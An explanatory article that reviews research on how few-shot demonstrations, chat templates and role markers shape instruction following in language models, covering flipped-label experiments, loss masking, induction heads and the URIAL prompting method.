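# How demonstrations and chat role markers affect instruction following in language models

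## What are demonstrations and role markers?

Demonstrations and role markers are parts of a language model's input that affect how reliably it follows instructions. A demonstration is an example input paired with the desired output. Developers write demonstrations to show a model what to do. A role marker labels a stretch of text with its speaker, which may be the system (normally the developer who set the model up), the user, the assistant (the model itself) or a tool such as a calculator. Chat software adds role markers around every message, usually out of the user's sight.

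### Tokens, base models and instruction-tuned models

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into units called tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives an average of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token in English. The words "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front can each become a different token, so a change of layout that a person would hardly notice can give the model a different input.

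A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. Software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Developers first train a model to make these predictions on a huge body of text, which produces a base model. Meta's guide to its Llama 4 models, *Llama 4*, has an example of how a base model behaves. The prompt gives two fruits with their French names and then breaks off after "cherry is". The model supplies "cerise" and continues through eleven more fruits, in roughly alphabetical order, until the printed output stops at "pear". It adds those eleven without being asked because a list of fruit tends to continue with more fruit.

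An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further to carry out requests, usually in a chat format. It still works by continuing a sequence. *Chat templates*, from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, explains that a chat program's list of messages is converted into one token sequence before the model receives it, and the reply is whatever the model adds at the end.

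### In-context learning

The usual terms for demonstrations come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the base model GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no demonstrations. A one-shot prompt contains one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt contains anywhere from a handful to dozens. GPT-3's input limit of 2,048 tokens left room for between 10 and 100. Many-shot prompts, which contain dozens to thousands, became practical only when models could take much longer inputs. Meta reports a limit of 10 million tokens for the smaller of its Llama 4 models.

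In all these settings, only the prompt changes, while the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. A change in behaviour that comes from the prompt alone is called in-context learning. Despite the word "learning", Brown and colleagues left open whether a model picks up a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training.

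*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) defines in-context learning as any use of earlier context that improves later predictions, which includes the use of plain instructions and prompts that ask a model to play a character. On that view, demonstrations, instructions and role markers all affect the model through in-context learning, so it makes sense to study them together. A "role prompt" sets up a persona, for example by introducing the answer as the work of a masterful French translator, whereas a role in a chat is only a label for whose message a piece of text is.

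### One request in four forms

Suppose a company wants a model to sort its support emails into three groups. As zero-shot plain text, the whole input could be this:

```
Label the email as billing, technical or account.
Email: You charged me twice in March.
Label:
```

The text stops where the answer should start. To make it few-shot, the company adds solved cases between the instruction and the new email:

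```
Label the email as billing, technical or account.
Email: The app closes whenever I open a file.
Label: technical
Email: Please change the address on my profile.
Label: account
Email: You charged me twice in March.
Label:
```

GPT-3's prompts followed the same format. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reproduces one that begins with the instruction "Translate English to French:". Pairs such as "sea otter" and "loutre de mer" follow, joined by an arrow, and the prompt ends with "cheese" and an arrow.

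In a chat, the company can provide the few-shot text in two ways. It can paste all of it into a single user message, or it can split each demonstration into a user message containing the email and an assistant message containing the label. The company writes these assistant messages, called prewritten assistant turns, but the role markers present them as the model's own earlier replies. The table lists the pieces of text in the order the model receives them, with the role that the markers assign to each.

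| Text, in order | Role if the demonstrations share one message | Role if each demonstration is an exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Label the email as billing, technical or account. | user | user |
| Email: The app closes whenever I open a file. Label: | user | user |
| technical | user | assistant (prewritten) |
| Email: Please change the address on my profile. Label: | user | user |
| account | user | assistant (prewritten) |
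| Email: You charged me twice in March. Label: | user | user |
| (nothing yet: the model writes here) | assistant | assistant |

Both columns end with the start of a reply. Before that, the middle column has one finished message and the right-hand column has five (the instruction and the first email share one). The words are the same in both, and only two of them, "technical" and "account", change speaker. But the right-hand column also has more markers, which separate each email from its label.

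Both versions are used in practice. According to *Chat Templates*, from the lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for testing language models, the program produces the second version by default when a tester turns on chat formatting, and the first if the tester asks for it.

### What a chat template adds

A chat template turns a list of messages into one sequence. For each message, it writes one or two opening tokens, the name of the role, the message itself and a closing token. After the last message, it usually adds the opening of an assistant message, and the model's reply begins there. Hugging Face warns that without this opening, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

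Developers can write the first words of the model's reply themselves, which is called prefilling. If they start a record in JSON, a common format for structured data, the model continues the record. A prewritten assistant turn is instead a complete message that ends with the closing token, and the model writes its own text in a later message.

Each family of models has its own template. Two published ones, from Meta's guide to Llama 4 and from the documentation in which OpenAI describes harmony, the format of its open-weight gpt-oss models, compare like this:

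| Part of the message | Llama 4 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the role name | a token that opens a header | a token that opens a message |
| After the role name | a token that closes the header | a token that announces the text |
| After the text | an end-of-turn token | an end-of-message token |
| Roles in the published examples | system, user, assistant, and a tool role under the name "ipython" | system, developer, user, assistant |
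| Where the input stops | after the complete assistant header | after the word "assistant", with the header unfinished |

The last row reflects a difference in design. Every gpt-oss message must name a channel, such as one for reasoning or one for the final answer, so the model has to complete its own header before writing the text.

Even closely related models can use different templates. Meta's *Llama 3* arranges its headers the same way as Llama 4 but spells the tokens differently. The templates differ more between two chat models that different teams built on the same base model, Mistral-7B. One puts a tag before and after each user message and has no marker for the assistant, while the other, Zephyr, opens every message with a token that names the role.

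### Where the markers get their effect

The network has no built-in mechanism for handling role markers differently from other tokens. It converts every token into a list of numbers and passes it through the same layers, whether the token is a role marker or part of the word "billing". A marker that never occurred in training would give the model about as much information as a nonsense syllable.

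Developers make an instruction-tuned model by collecting conversations, formatting them with the template and adjusting the weights so that the model gives the right next token a higher probability. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the guide to the company's own training tool, lists a template and a set of conversations as the two requirements. In this data, helpful answers repeatedly follow an open assistant marker, so a helpful answer becomes the likely continuation of that marker. The model also has to produce the closing token at the right moment, or the reply will run on as the list of fruit did. Hugging Face therefore tells developers to match the model's stop token to the template.

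Usually only the assistant's text counts towards the training error, or loss. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, write the conventional loss in this way:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{|R_i|} \log P\left(r_i^{(j)} \mid P_i,\, r_i^{(1)},\dots,r_i^{(j-1)}\right)}{\sum_i |R_i|}$$

Here $P_i$ is the prompt of the $i$-th training example, $R_i$ is its reply, $|R_i|$ is the reply's length in tokens, and $r_i^{(j)}$ is the reply's $j$-th token. The formula averages, over all reply tokens, how improbable the model's predictions made each one. The prompt appears only after the vertical bar, as context. The model is therefore trained to predict what the assistant writes next from users' messages and the markers around them, but not to write those messages.

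Developers differ in which tokens they count toward the training loss. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, describes leaving out the user's instructions and the control tokens. Hugging Face's tool excludes the prompt from the loss by default for prompt-completion pairs, but for whole conversations the developer has to switch on an option to count only assistant messages.

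Chatterjee and colleagues also tested whether the convention is the best choice. They fine-tuned five base models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets, varying the weight of prompt tokens and reply tokens in the loss, for a total of 525 trained models. The conventional setting never had the best average score across five benchmarks. The best setting beat it by a relative 6.55% on average. That figure is biased upward because it compares the best of 35 settings, chosen on the same benchmarks that measure the gain, with a single fixed one. A side result is more relevant to role markers. In many cases, training on the prompts alone, with no loss on the replies, also made a base model better at following instructions, so the usual loss on assistant text is evidently not the only way to teach this ability.

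If the effect of role markers comes from training, it should depend on whether a prompt matches the format used in that training. Developers' warnings suggest that it does. OpenAI, for example, states in its documentation that gpt-oss will not work correctly without the harmony format, but experiments are needed to measure how much worse the model performs without it.

### How studies measure a change

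Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. A tester can determine the model's answer by searching its written reply for a label or by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the permitted labels. With the first method, measured accuracy also depends on the scorer's rules. If the scorer accepts only the word "billing", a reply such as "This looks like a billing problem" counts as an error, and a prompt that merely makes replies shorter will seem to make the model more accurate. The second method avoids this problem but requires access to the probabilities. The lm-evaluation-harness supports it only through interfaces that take raw text, not a list of messages.

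The instruction-following rate is the share of replies that do what the instruction asked. It can differ from accuracy. For example, "Billing!" can be the right label but still break a rule requiring lower case and no punctuation. When an instruction has several requirements, the rate also depends on whether we count individual requirements or whole replies. If a model meets each of five requirements 80% of the time, independently of the others, its rate is 80% by requirement but about 33% by whole reply.

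The choice of test matters at least as much. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations with many requirements, models met only 37.5% of individual requirements on average. But the leading models score near the maximum on IFEval, an older test of single requests whose requirements a program can check. So a high score on short, single requests is weak evidence that a model will follow instructions well in long conversations.

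Two prompts can have equal accuracy and still produce different answers. To catch this, Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, use two measures. Accuracy change is the score with demonstrations in a given place minus the zero-shot score. Prediction change is the share of answers that flip when the demonstrations move away from their default place:

$$\Delta_{\text{pred}} = \frac{\text{number of answers that flip}}{\text{number of questions}}$$

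Suppose a company tests two layouts on 100 emails. Switching to the second layout makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. Accuracy stays the same, but 20% of the answers have flipped, so the layout determined where twenty customers' emails went. The share of answers that flip is always at least as large as the difference in accuracy between the two layouts, and it is often much larger.

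For summaries and other free text, Cobbina and Zhou count a flip when two outputs differ by more than 0.05 in ROUGE-L, a score for overlap with a reference text. This measure is rougher because two quite different summaries can overlap equally with the reference and so count as the same answer. Some answers also flip when the same prompt runs twice, because software often picks each token at random according to its probability. In that case, the share of flips means little until the tester subtracts the share that occurs by chance.

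### What a comparison can mix up

Two prompts may differ in content (which facts and examples they contain), position (where each piece appears), role (whose message each piece is in) and wording (the exact characters, including tags and spaces). Testers can easily change several of these when they mean to change only one. For example, turning on chat formatting in the lm-evaluation-harness adds role markers, splits the demonstrations into separate exchanges and removes the space before each answer. If the score changes, any of the three could be the cause.

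Moving the emails from the user message to the top of the system message has the same defect, because it changes both role and position. Cobbina and Zhou's design makes it possible to vary them separately. It places an identical block of five demonstrations at the start or end of either the system message or the user message. Moving the block within the system message changes only its position, while moving it from the end of the system message to the start of the user message changes its role but hardly changes its position.

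Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) separated the factors further in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They planted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's earlier reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In some conditions they repeated the statement in a message with another role, and a program confirmed that the copy was byte-for-byte identical. Over 30 problems, Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model, named and rejected the error in 16.7% of replies, which rose to 70.0% when the copy appeared in a system message between tags reading "memory".

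That copy, however, also made the statement appear twice and was the last thing before the request to check. So Chen and colleagues put a second copy in the same place but inside the model's own reasoning, and the share rose to only 23.3%, a difference that chance could explain. Repetition and position therefore did not explain the effect. Most of the apparent effect of the role depended on the word inside the tags. When a nonsense word replaced "memory" and the message kept its system role, the share was 30.0%.

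A template can spoil a comparison unnoticed, as happened with Gemma-3, another model in the same study. Its template has only two roles, user and model. It turns a system message into a user message and drops a tool message. On Gemma-3, the system and user conditions both scored 96.7%, and the tool condition scored 30.0%, the same as no copy at all, because the copy never reached the model.

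## What do models take from demonstrations?

In the support-email prompt, one demonstration pairs "The app closes whenever I open a file" with the label "technical". It contains four kinds of information. The word "technical" is one of the permitted answers, and the email is an example of the text to expect. The layout, an email followed by one lower-case word, shows the format of a reply. The pairing of the two is evidence of the rule that maps inputs to outputs. A person would probably think the pairing was the whole point of the example. Since 2022, researchers have altered each kind of information separately to find out which ones models use.

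### Random labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models, from GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) to GPT-3 (175 billion), on classification and multiple-choice tasks from 26 datasets. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations. Replacing the label in every demonstration with one drawn at random from the permitted set lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

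The paper counts 12 models because it used each of the six in two ways. The direct method picks the label that is most probable given the input, while the channel method picks the label that makes the input most probable.

Other changes hurt performance more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups that Min and colleagues tried. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points for the direct method but by at most 2 for the channel method, probably because the channel method never has to produce a label. Even random words were better than no labels, since they kept the format of paired inputs and labels.

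So these models took the possible answers, the kind of input and the format from the demonstrations. They relied mostly on what they had already learned about words such as "positive" to match inputs to answers. But random labels are a weak test of whether a model can learn a mapping from its prompt. With two labels, about half of the random ones are correct, so the prompt contains noise rather than a different rule that the model could learn.

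*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports the same result for random labels on newer base models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B, but also shows cases where it doesn't hold. In the main task, models labeled short descriptions as "dog" or "cat". When all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", the models got at most 12% of the dog descriptions right, compared with 51% to 86% with balanced labels. Qwen3-8B still got 42% right when seven of the eight labels were "cat", but 0% when all eight were. When the labels were five nonsense words, four models gave "dog" a probability below 0.2%.

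Liu concludes that models treat the labels they have seen as the complete list of answers. The nonsense-word result fits this conclusion well. The all-"cat" result is harder to interpret, because eight identical labels are also fair evidence that the answer is always "cat". The test sets were also small, and several models were near chance even with balanced labels.

Models can still follow the required answer format when the demonstrations pair inputs with the wrong labels. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) found that shuffling the labels among audio clips did not change how often two audio-language models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal, replied in that format.

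Training on demonstrations shows a similar pattern. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) instruction-tuned a 770-million-parameter model on examples whose answers had the right form but were wrong. With up to 50 training items per task, it did almost as well as a model tuned on correct examples. Much of the benefit came from learning which answers were allowed. On classification tasks, a program that guessed at random among the permitted labels scored 42.6%, about the same as a lightly tuned model.

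Wrong examples in the prompt at test time lowered the scores of Kung and Peng's models. Most of the affected tasks were analogies, not classification. A plausible explanation is that a model can recognize a sentiment task from the words "positive" and "negative", whereas an analogy's rule may be visible only in its examples.

### A flipped-label prompt, worked by hand

Flipped labels are a harder test because they replace the expected rule with its opposite. They set the demonstrations against the model's semantic prior, which is what it already expects a label to mean. Here is a short example:

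```
Label the review as POS or NEG.
Review: I laughed from start to finish.
Label: NEG
Review: Two hours I will never get back.
Label: POS
Review: The best thing I have seen all year.
Label:
```

The first demonstration pairs praise with NEG. The label could be a mistake, every review could get NEG, or someone could have swapped the labels. The second demonstration pairs a complaint with POS, which rules out the second explanation. Two mistakes in a row are possible but less likely than a swap. The final review is praise, so it gets NEG if the labels are swapped and POS if they have their ordinary meaning.

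The score depends on which answer the tester counts as correct. Most studies count the true label, POS, as correct, so a low score means that the model followed the demonstrations. A model that labels 90% of ordinary reviews correctly and applies the swap perfectly would score 10%. A score near 50% is ambiguous because the model may be guessing or following the swap on about half of the reviews.

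### Base models and instruction-tuned models

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues gave models six two-label tasks with 16 demonstrations per class. They flipped a growing share of the demonstration labels, from none to all, and scored the models' answers against the true labels. Small models hardly changed their answers, but large ones often followed the flipped labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all of them flipped. GPT-3's accuracy fell no lower than about 50%, even at its largest size.

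Wei, Wei and colleagues isolated the effect of instruction tuning by comparing Google's PaLM base models with Flan-PaLM, their instruction-tuned versions. When every label in the demonstrations was flipped, PaLM's accuracy, measured against the original labels, fell as low as 31%. Flan-PaLM's never fell below chance at any size up to 540 billion parameters. Instruction tuning had made the models less likely to use a familiar word in an unfamiliar way.

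Instruction tuning improved the models' use of demonstrated mappings, but it strengthened their reliance on the labels' usual meanings more. When the labels were "foo" and "bar", which have no prior meaning to overcome, the smallest Flan-PaLM, which is instruction-tuned, beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 points.

An overlapping team at Google then tried to train models to rely more on demonstrations. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Flan-PaLM on prompts that had no instructions and used arbitrary numbers, words or strings of characters in place of the natural labels. The model could solve these prompts only by working out from the demonstrations how inputs mapped to labels. The training data came from 22 datasets and contained no flipped labels.

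Symbol tuning raised scores on flipped labels by 26.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 for the 62-billion one and 34.0 for the 540-billion one. Wei, Hou and colleagues counted the flipped label as correct, so a higher score means the model followed the demonstrations more often. Even so, average accuracy was not significantly better than guessing. The tuned models followed flipped labels about as well as the original base models, or somewhat better. The smallest model also lost 6.3 points on ordinary prompts with instructions and natural labels, while the larger ones improved slightly.

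*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) also finds that training helps where prompting falls short. It uses a task that asks whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "Yes" and "No" swapped. Prompting alone did very badly, while fine-tuning did much better, especially when the training prompts included demonstrations.

### Flipped labels on newer models

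Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, with k = 1, 2, 4 and 8 demonstrations. The table shows accuracy on SST-2, a dataset of film reviews with two labels. Answers are scored against the true labels, so lower accuracy in the flipped columns means that more answers follow the flipped labels.

| Model | Correct labels, k = 8 | Flipped, k = 1 | Flipped, k = 2 | Flipped, k = 4 | Flipped, k = 8 |
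|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 91.9% | 78.5% | 83.4% | 66.4% | 37.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 92.5% | 86.6% | 76.4% | 68.6% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruct | 90.7% | 76.1% | 71.7% | 68.0% | 55.8% |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 91.8% | 87.3% | 87.0% | 80.7% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 92.3% | 78.3% | 64.7% | 52.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B, instruct | 84.2% | 84.0% | 79.2% | 73.5% | 66.9% |
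| Gemma-3-4B, instruct | 90.7% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B, instruct | 93.1% | 90.1% | 85.0% | 73.0% | 63.0% |

The semantic override rate does not support Krishna Kumar's conclusion that models of this size cannot flip their labels. The rate was exactly zero everywhere, but it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label. No answer can match both, so the rate would be zero even for a model that followed the flip perfectly.

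The accuracies, however, suggest that models can learn to follow flipped labels if given enough demonstrations. With eight flipped demonstrations, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B gave the flipped label for 52.6% of the reviews, up from 13.4% with one. For most of the models, accuracy was still falling steeply at eight demonstrations, and Wei, Wei and colleagues had used 32. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also found that a model came to follow flipped sentiment labels, though it needed many more demonstrations for this than to take on a persona.

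Krishna Kumar's data also support the earlier comparison of base and instruction-tuned models. With eight flipped demonstrations, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate than the instruction-tuned version on six of the eight tasks. This comparison covers one pair of models from 2024. The only 2025 models in the table are the three Gemma 3 models, and the study doesn't include their base versions.

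Instruction-tuned models sometimes follow demonstrations whose labels have been changed. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave the 2024 model Llama-3.3-70B reports of political violence to classify, each with the 20 most similar labelled reports as demonstrations. When they swapped the labels "assassination" and "terrorism" in the demonstrations, the model's F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly applied labels, fell from about 0.81 to 0.40, measured against the original labels. Adding written definitions of the original categories raised it only to 0.43.

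The choice of demonstrations probably explains much of this. On average, 76% of the retrieved reports had the same label, so a model could do well by copying the most common label. A simple program that did this achieved about 90% of the improvement that the demonstrations gave another model, Mistral-7B. "Assassination" and "terrorism" are also closer in meaning than "positive" and "negative", so the model has a weaker prior to overcome.

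### Induction heads and function vectors

The two main proposals for how a demonstration changes the answer inside the network both involve attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the one the model is processing.

An induction head copies a pattern from earlier in the prompt. If "zorp" followed "quil" earlier and "quil" appears again, the head finds the earlier "quil" and makes "zorp" more likely to come next. But exact copying cannot solve the flipped-label prompt above, because both NEG and POS have followed "Label:". The head would have to match the new review to earlier reviews of the same kind.

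A function vector is a compact internal description of the task. To compute it, researchers find the attention heads that matter most to the answer, average each head's output over many prompts for the same task, and add the averages. On this account, rather than copying a particular label, the heads pass on a summary such as "give the opposite sentiment", which the model applies to the new input.

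*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters use demonstrations, given as short lists of labelled sentences. In Qwen3-4B, about twenty attention heads in the middle layers record each sentence's class, such as praise or complaint, at the label that follows it. About ninety heads in later layers then find the labels whose recorded class matches the new sentence and copy them. Gao and Gao describe these later heads as induction heads that match a class of sentence rather than an exact token.

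They tested this by replacing the sentence in one demonstration with one from the opposite class, then copying only selected activations from the changed prompt into the original. The part of the label's activations that the later heads use for matching accounted for most of the change in the answer. Using a replacement sentence from the same class had almost no effect.

Models can also learn a mapping without attention heads. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), Mamba models, which have no attention heads, learned flipped labels from demonstrations, although models with attention gained more from additional examples.

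Gao and Gao also measured how far demonstrations and word meanings each push the answer. For every prompt, they took the log-probability of the label that the demonstrations call for, minus that of the other label. Call this margin $m_{\text{nat}}$ with ordinary labels and $m_{\text{flip}}$ with flipped ones. In the ordinary prompt the two influences add up, and in the flipped prompt they oppose each other, so their sizes are:

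$$R = \frac{m_{\text{nat}} + m_{\text{flip}}}{2}, \qquad P = \frac{m_{\text{nat}} - m_{\text{flip}}}{2}$$

Here $R$ is the pull of the demonstrations and $P$ is the pull of the words' meaning. In the smallest Qwen3 base model, with 0.6 billion parameters, $R$ was 1.07 and $P$ was 1.10, so flipped demonstrations and word meanings almost cancelled out. In the 8-billion-parameter model, $R$ was 3.90 and $P$ was 2.85, which made the demonstrated label nearly three times as likely as the other one. Both pulls were stronger in the larger model, but the pull of the demonstrations grew more. Wei, Wei and colleagues found the same trend with size in far larger models, and these results reproduce it in a model family from 2025.

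Instruction tuning multiplied both influences by about 2.5 in Qwen3-4B, and the ratio of $P$ to $R$ rose only from 0.88 to 0.92. This shift is in the same direction as the one from PaLM to Flan-PaLM, but much smaller. One pair of models is not enough evidence to tell whether current instruction tuning does less to favour the prior than earlier tuning did.

### Structure the model had already represented

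A demonstration can also improve an answer without supplying the information the answer depends on. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) built puzzles on a hidden grid with a fruit in each square. The prompt listed the fruits along a random walk between neighbouring squares. A few pairs, such as "lime" to "fig", then illustrated a move of two squares to the right, and the model had to make the same move from another fruit.

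Each demonstration was a solved puzzle with the fruits in different places, so it didn't reveal where the fruits were in the final puzzle. Even so, adding demonstrations raised the accuracy of three Qwen3 base models on all five grid layouts. Accuracy also improved in tests on Llama 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 models.

To find out what had changed, Matsutani and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the model's internal activations which fruits were neighbours. The probe worked about equally well with no demonstrations and with 32. So the model had already represented the grid from the random walk alone, but it made little use of that representation without demonstrations.

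Matsutani and colleagues then erased the information about the grid from the activations and, for comparison, erased an unrelated part of the same size. The extra damage from erasing the grid information was greater when the prompt contained demonstrations, which is evidence that the demonstrations had made the model rely more on the grid. They note that this explains only part of the improvement, because demonstrations can also teach shortcuts, such as ruling out some of the candidate fruits.

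Brown and colleagues asked whether demonstrations teach a model a new task or help it recognise one it already knows. These puzzles don't fit either description neatly. The arrangement of fruits was new, so the model could not have remembered it from training, but the demonstrations did not teach the arrangement either.

### Can demonstrations turn a base model into an assistant?

If a base model already has most of what an assistant needs, a few good examples might be enough to bring it out. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version. They checked how highly the base model ranked each token in the chat model's replies, given the same preceding text. The token ranked first in 77.7% of cases and in the top three in 92.2%. The tokens that differed were mostly words of style or caution, such as "Thank" and "However".

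They then wrote a fixed prompt, called URIAL, to supply that style without any training. It describes a helpful and honest assistant and gives worked examples, normally three. The sample answers open warmly, use numbered points where useful and end with a short summary. One responds to a harmful request by explaining the problem and suggesting something better. With three examples, the whole prompt is 1,011 tokens long.

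Lin and colleagues tested it on 1,000 requests. OpenAI models rated the replies from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. The table gives the averages.

| Base model | No examples | URIAL, K = 1 | URIAL, K = 3 | URIAL, K = 8 | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | not reported | 4.33 | 4.37 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | not reported | 4.63 | 4.62 | 4.44 |
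| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.62 | 4.74 | not reported | 4.67 |

On the two stronger base models, prompting with three examples scored higher than the developers' tuning. Going from three examples to eight made Llama-2-7B safer but lowered its scores on the other five qualities. Style also mattered greatly, since plain examples, without URIAL's polished answers or its description of the assistant, raised Llama-2-7B's score only to 3.18. But a prompt designed to produce engaging, clear replies is likely to have an advantage on a test that rates those qualities.

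Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried URIAL on more models and on MT-Bench, an established test in which each request has a follow-up. GPT-4 scores the replies from 1 to 10. These are some of the results:

| Model | First turn, base with URIAL | First turn, tuned | Second turn, base with URIAL | Second turn, tuned |
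|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On first turns, URIAL was ahead for two models, both of which Lin and colleagues had used, and never more than 1.5 points behind for the rest. On second turns, it was behind for every model, by as much as 4 points for GPT-4. Llama 3.1 was the newest family that Zhao and colleagues tested, so these scores provide little evidence of how close URIAL would bring a base model of 2025 or 2026 to its tuned version.

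URIAL's first-turn performance comes partly from its decoding settings, which always choose the most probable token after penalizing tokens that have already appeared. With those settings and no examples, the Mistral-7B v0.2 base model scored 6.61, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The base model's score depended heavily on the settings, while the tuned model's changed little. One benefit of fine-tuning, then, is that the model still produces good text when tokens are sampled more randomly.

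Zhao and colleagues also adapted the random-label test to open-ended requests by moving each sample answer to the wrong question. This lowered Mistral-7B v0.2's first-turn score from 6.99 to 5.04, below the 6.52 it scored without any examples. Answers from an unrelated kind of task lowered it to 4.13. With the questions removed and only the answers left, the model scored 6.94, almost as high as with correctly paired questions and answers. Min and colleagues' finding about random labels does not hold for requests with long, free-form replies.

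Two-turn examples partly fixed the weakness on second turns. URIAL's examples each stop after one answer, so Zhao and colleagues added a follow-up question and reply to each, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three more two-turn examples, with a tag to separate them, raised it to 6.71, still below the tuned model's 7.73.

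## How many demonstrations help, and which ones?

More demonstrations do not always improve a prompt, as Llama-2-7B's results with eight URIAL examples showed. One explanation is that a demonstration helps when it contains information the instruction lacks. The instruction in the support-email prompt lists three labels but doesn't specify which one applies to a complaint about a locked account. A labeled example of such a complaint would show the model which label to use. If the model would have chosen the right label anyway, the example only makes the prompt longer. If so, demonstrations should matter most when the instruction leaves out a rule and make no difference when the instruction is complete.

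### Scores as demonstrations are added

On TriviaQA, GPT-3 gained more from its first demonstration than from all later ones combined. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, a 2024 paper from Google DeepMind, tested prompts with hundreds and thousands of demonstrations and reported gains on a wide range of tasks.

O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025), in *MATHEMAGIC*, measured the effect of the number of demonstrations on a task whose rule was missing from the instruction. They took simple calculations from a set of school maths problems and changed the rules of arithmetic in one of nine ways. In one version, a plus sign means multiplication. In another, every result is 5 too high, so 123 + 10 = 138. The system message told the model that the notation had changed but not how. A model that ignores the change should score about 20%, because ordinary arithmetic still gives the right answer to about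 that share of the problems.

| Model | No demonstrations | 8 | 64 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.8% | 73.3% | 83.3% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 18.9% | 61.4% | 64.3% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 40.3% | 44.3% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.8% | 40.8% | 46.8% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.0% | 29.1% | 34.7% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.4% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 16.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.4% | 28.5% | 32.7% | too long for its input |

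GPT-5 gained 53.5 points from the first eight demonstrations. Its score began to level off at around 32, and going from 64 to 512 added only 3.9 points. Llama 3 8B improved slowly, then dropped sharply after 128 demonstrations. Qwen2.5-1.5B learned almost nothing from any number of demonstrations.

With more demonstrations, Qwen2.5-72B gave the ordinary answer less often but misapplied the new rule more often. Training in ordinary mathematics did not help. The maths-specialised version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 20.4% with 64 demonstrations, 14.3 points below the general version.

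Matsutani and colleagues found a similar curve when they tested the three Qwen3 base models on fruit-grid puzzles with up to 32 demonstrations. The gains gradually shrank as the number of demonstrations rose.

Average accuracy curves can hide how much one prompt differs from another. In *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, Schoch and Ji (2025) drew 20 examples at random, shuffled them 20 times, and scored the model after adding each example in turn. They did this for five draws, giving 100 orderings for each pair of model and dataset. On average, most of the improvement came within the first eight examples, but in single orderings accuracy kept rising and falling through all 20.

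With nearly all of the models and datasets, a single example could be much better or much worse than none, depending on which example it was. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, and the newest were from the Llama 2 family, so the size of these effects may not carry over to current models. Still, a developer uses one particular prompt, and the best number of examples for it may be far from the number at which average performance levels off.

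### Learning the format or learning the task

Scores can rise with more demonstrations without the model getting better at the task. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave models chain-of-thought demonstrations, which show the reasoning as well as the answer. These were worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Each GSM8K solution ends with four hash signs and the final number.

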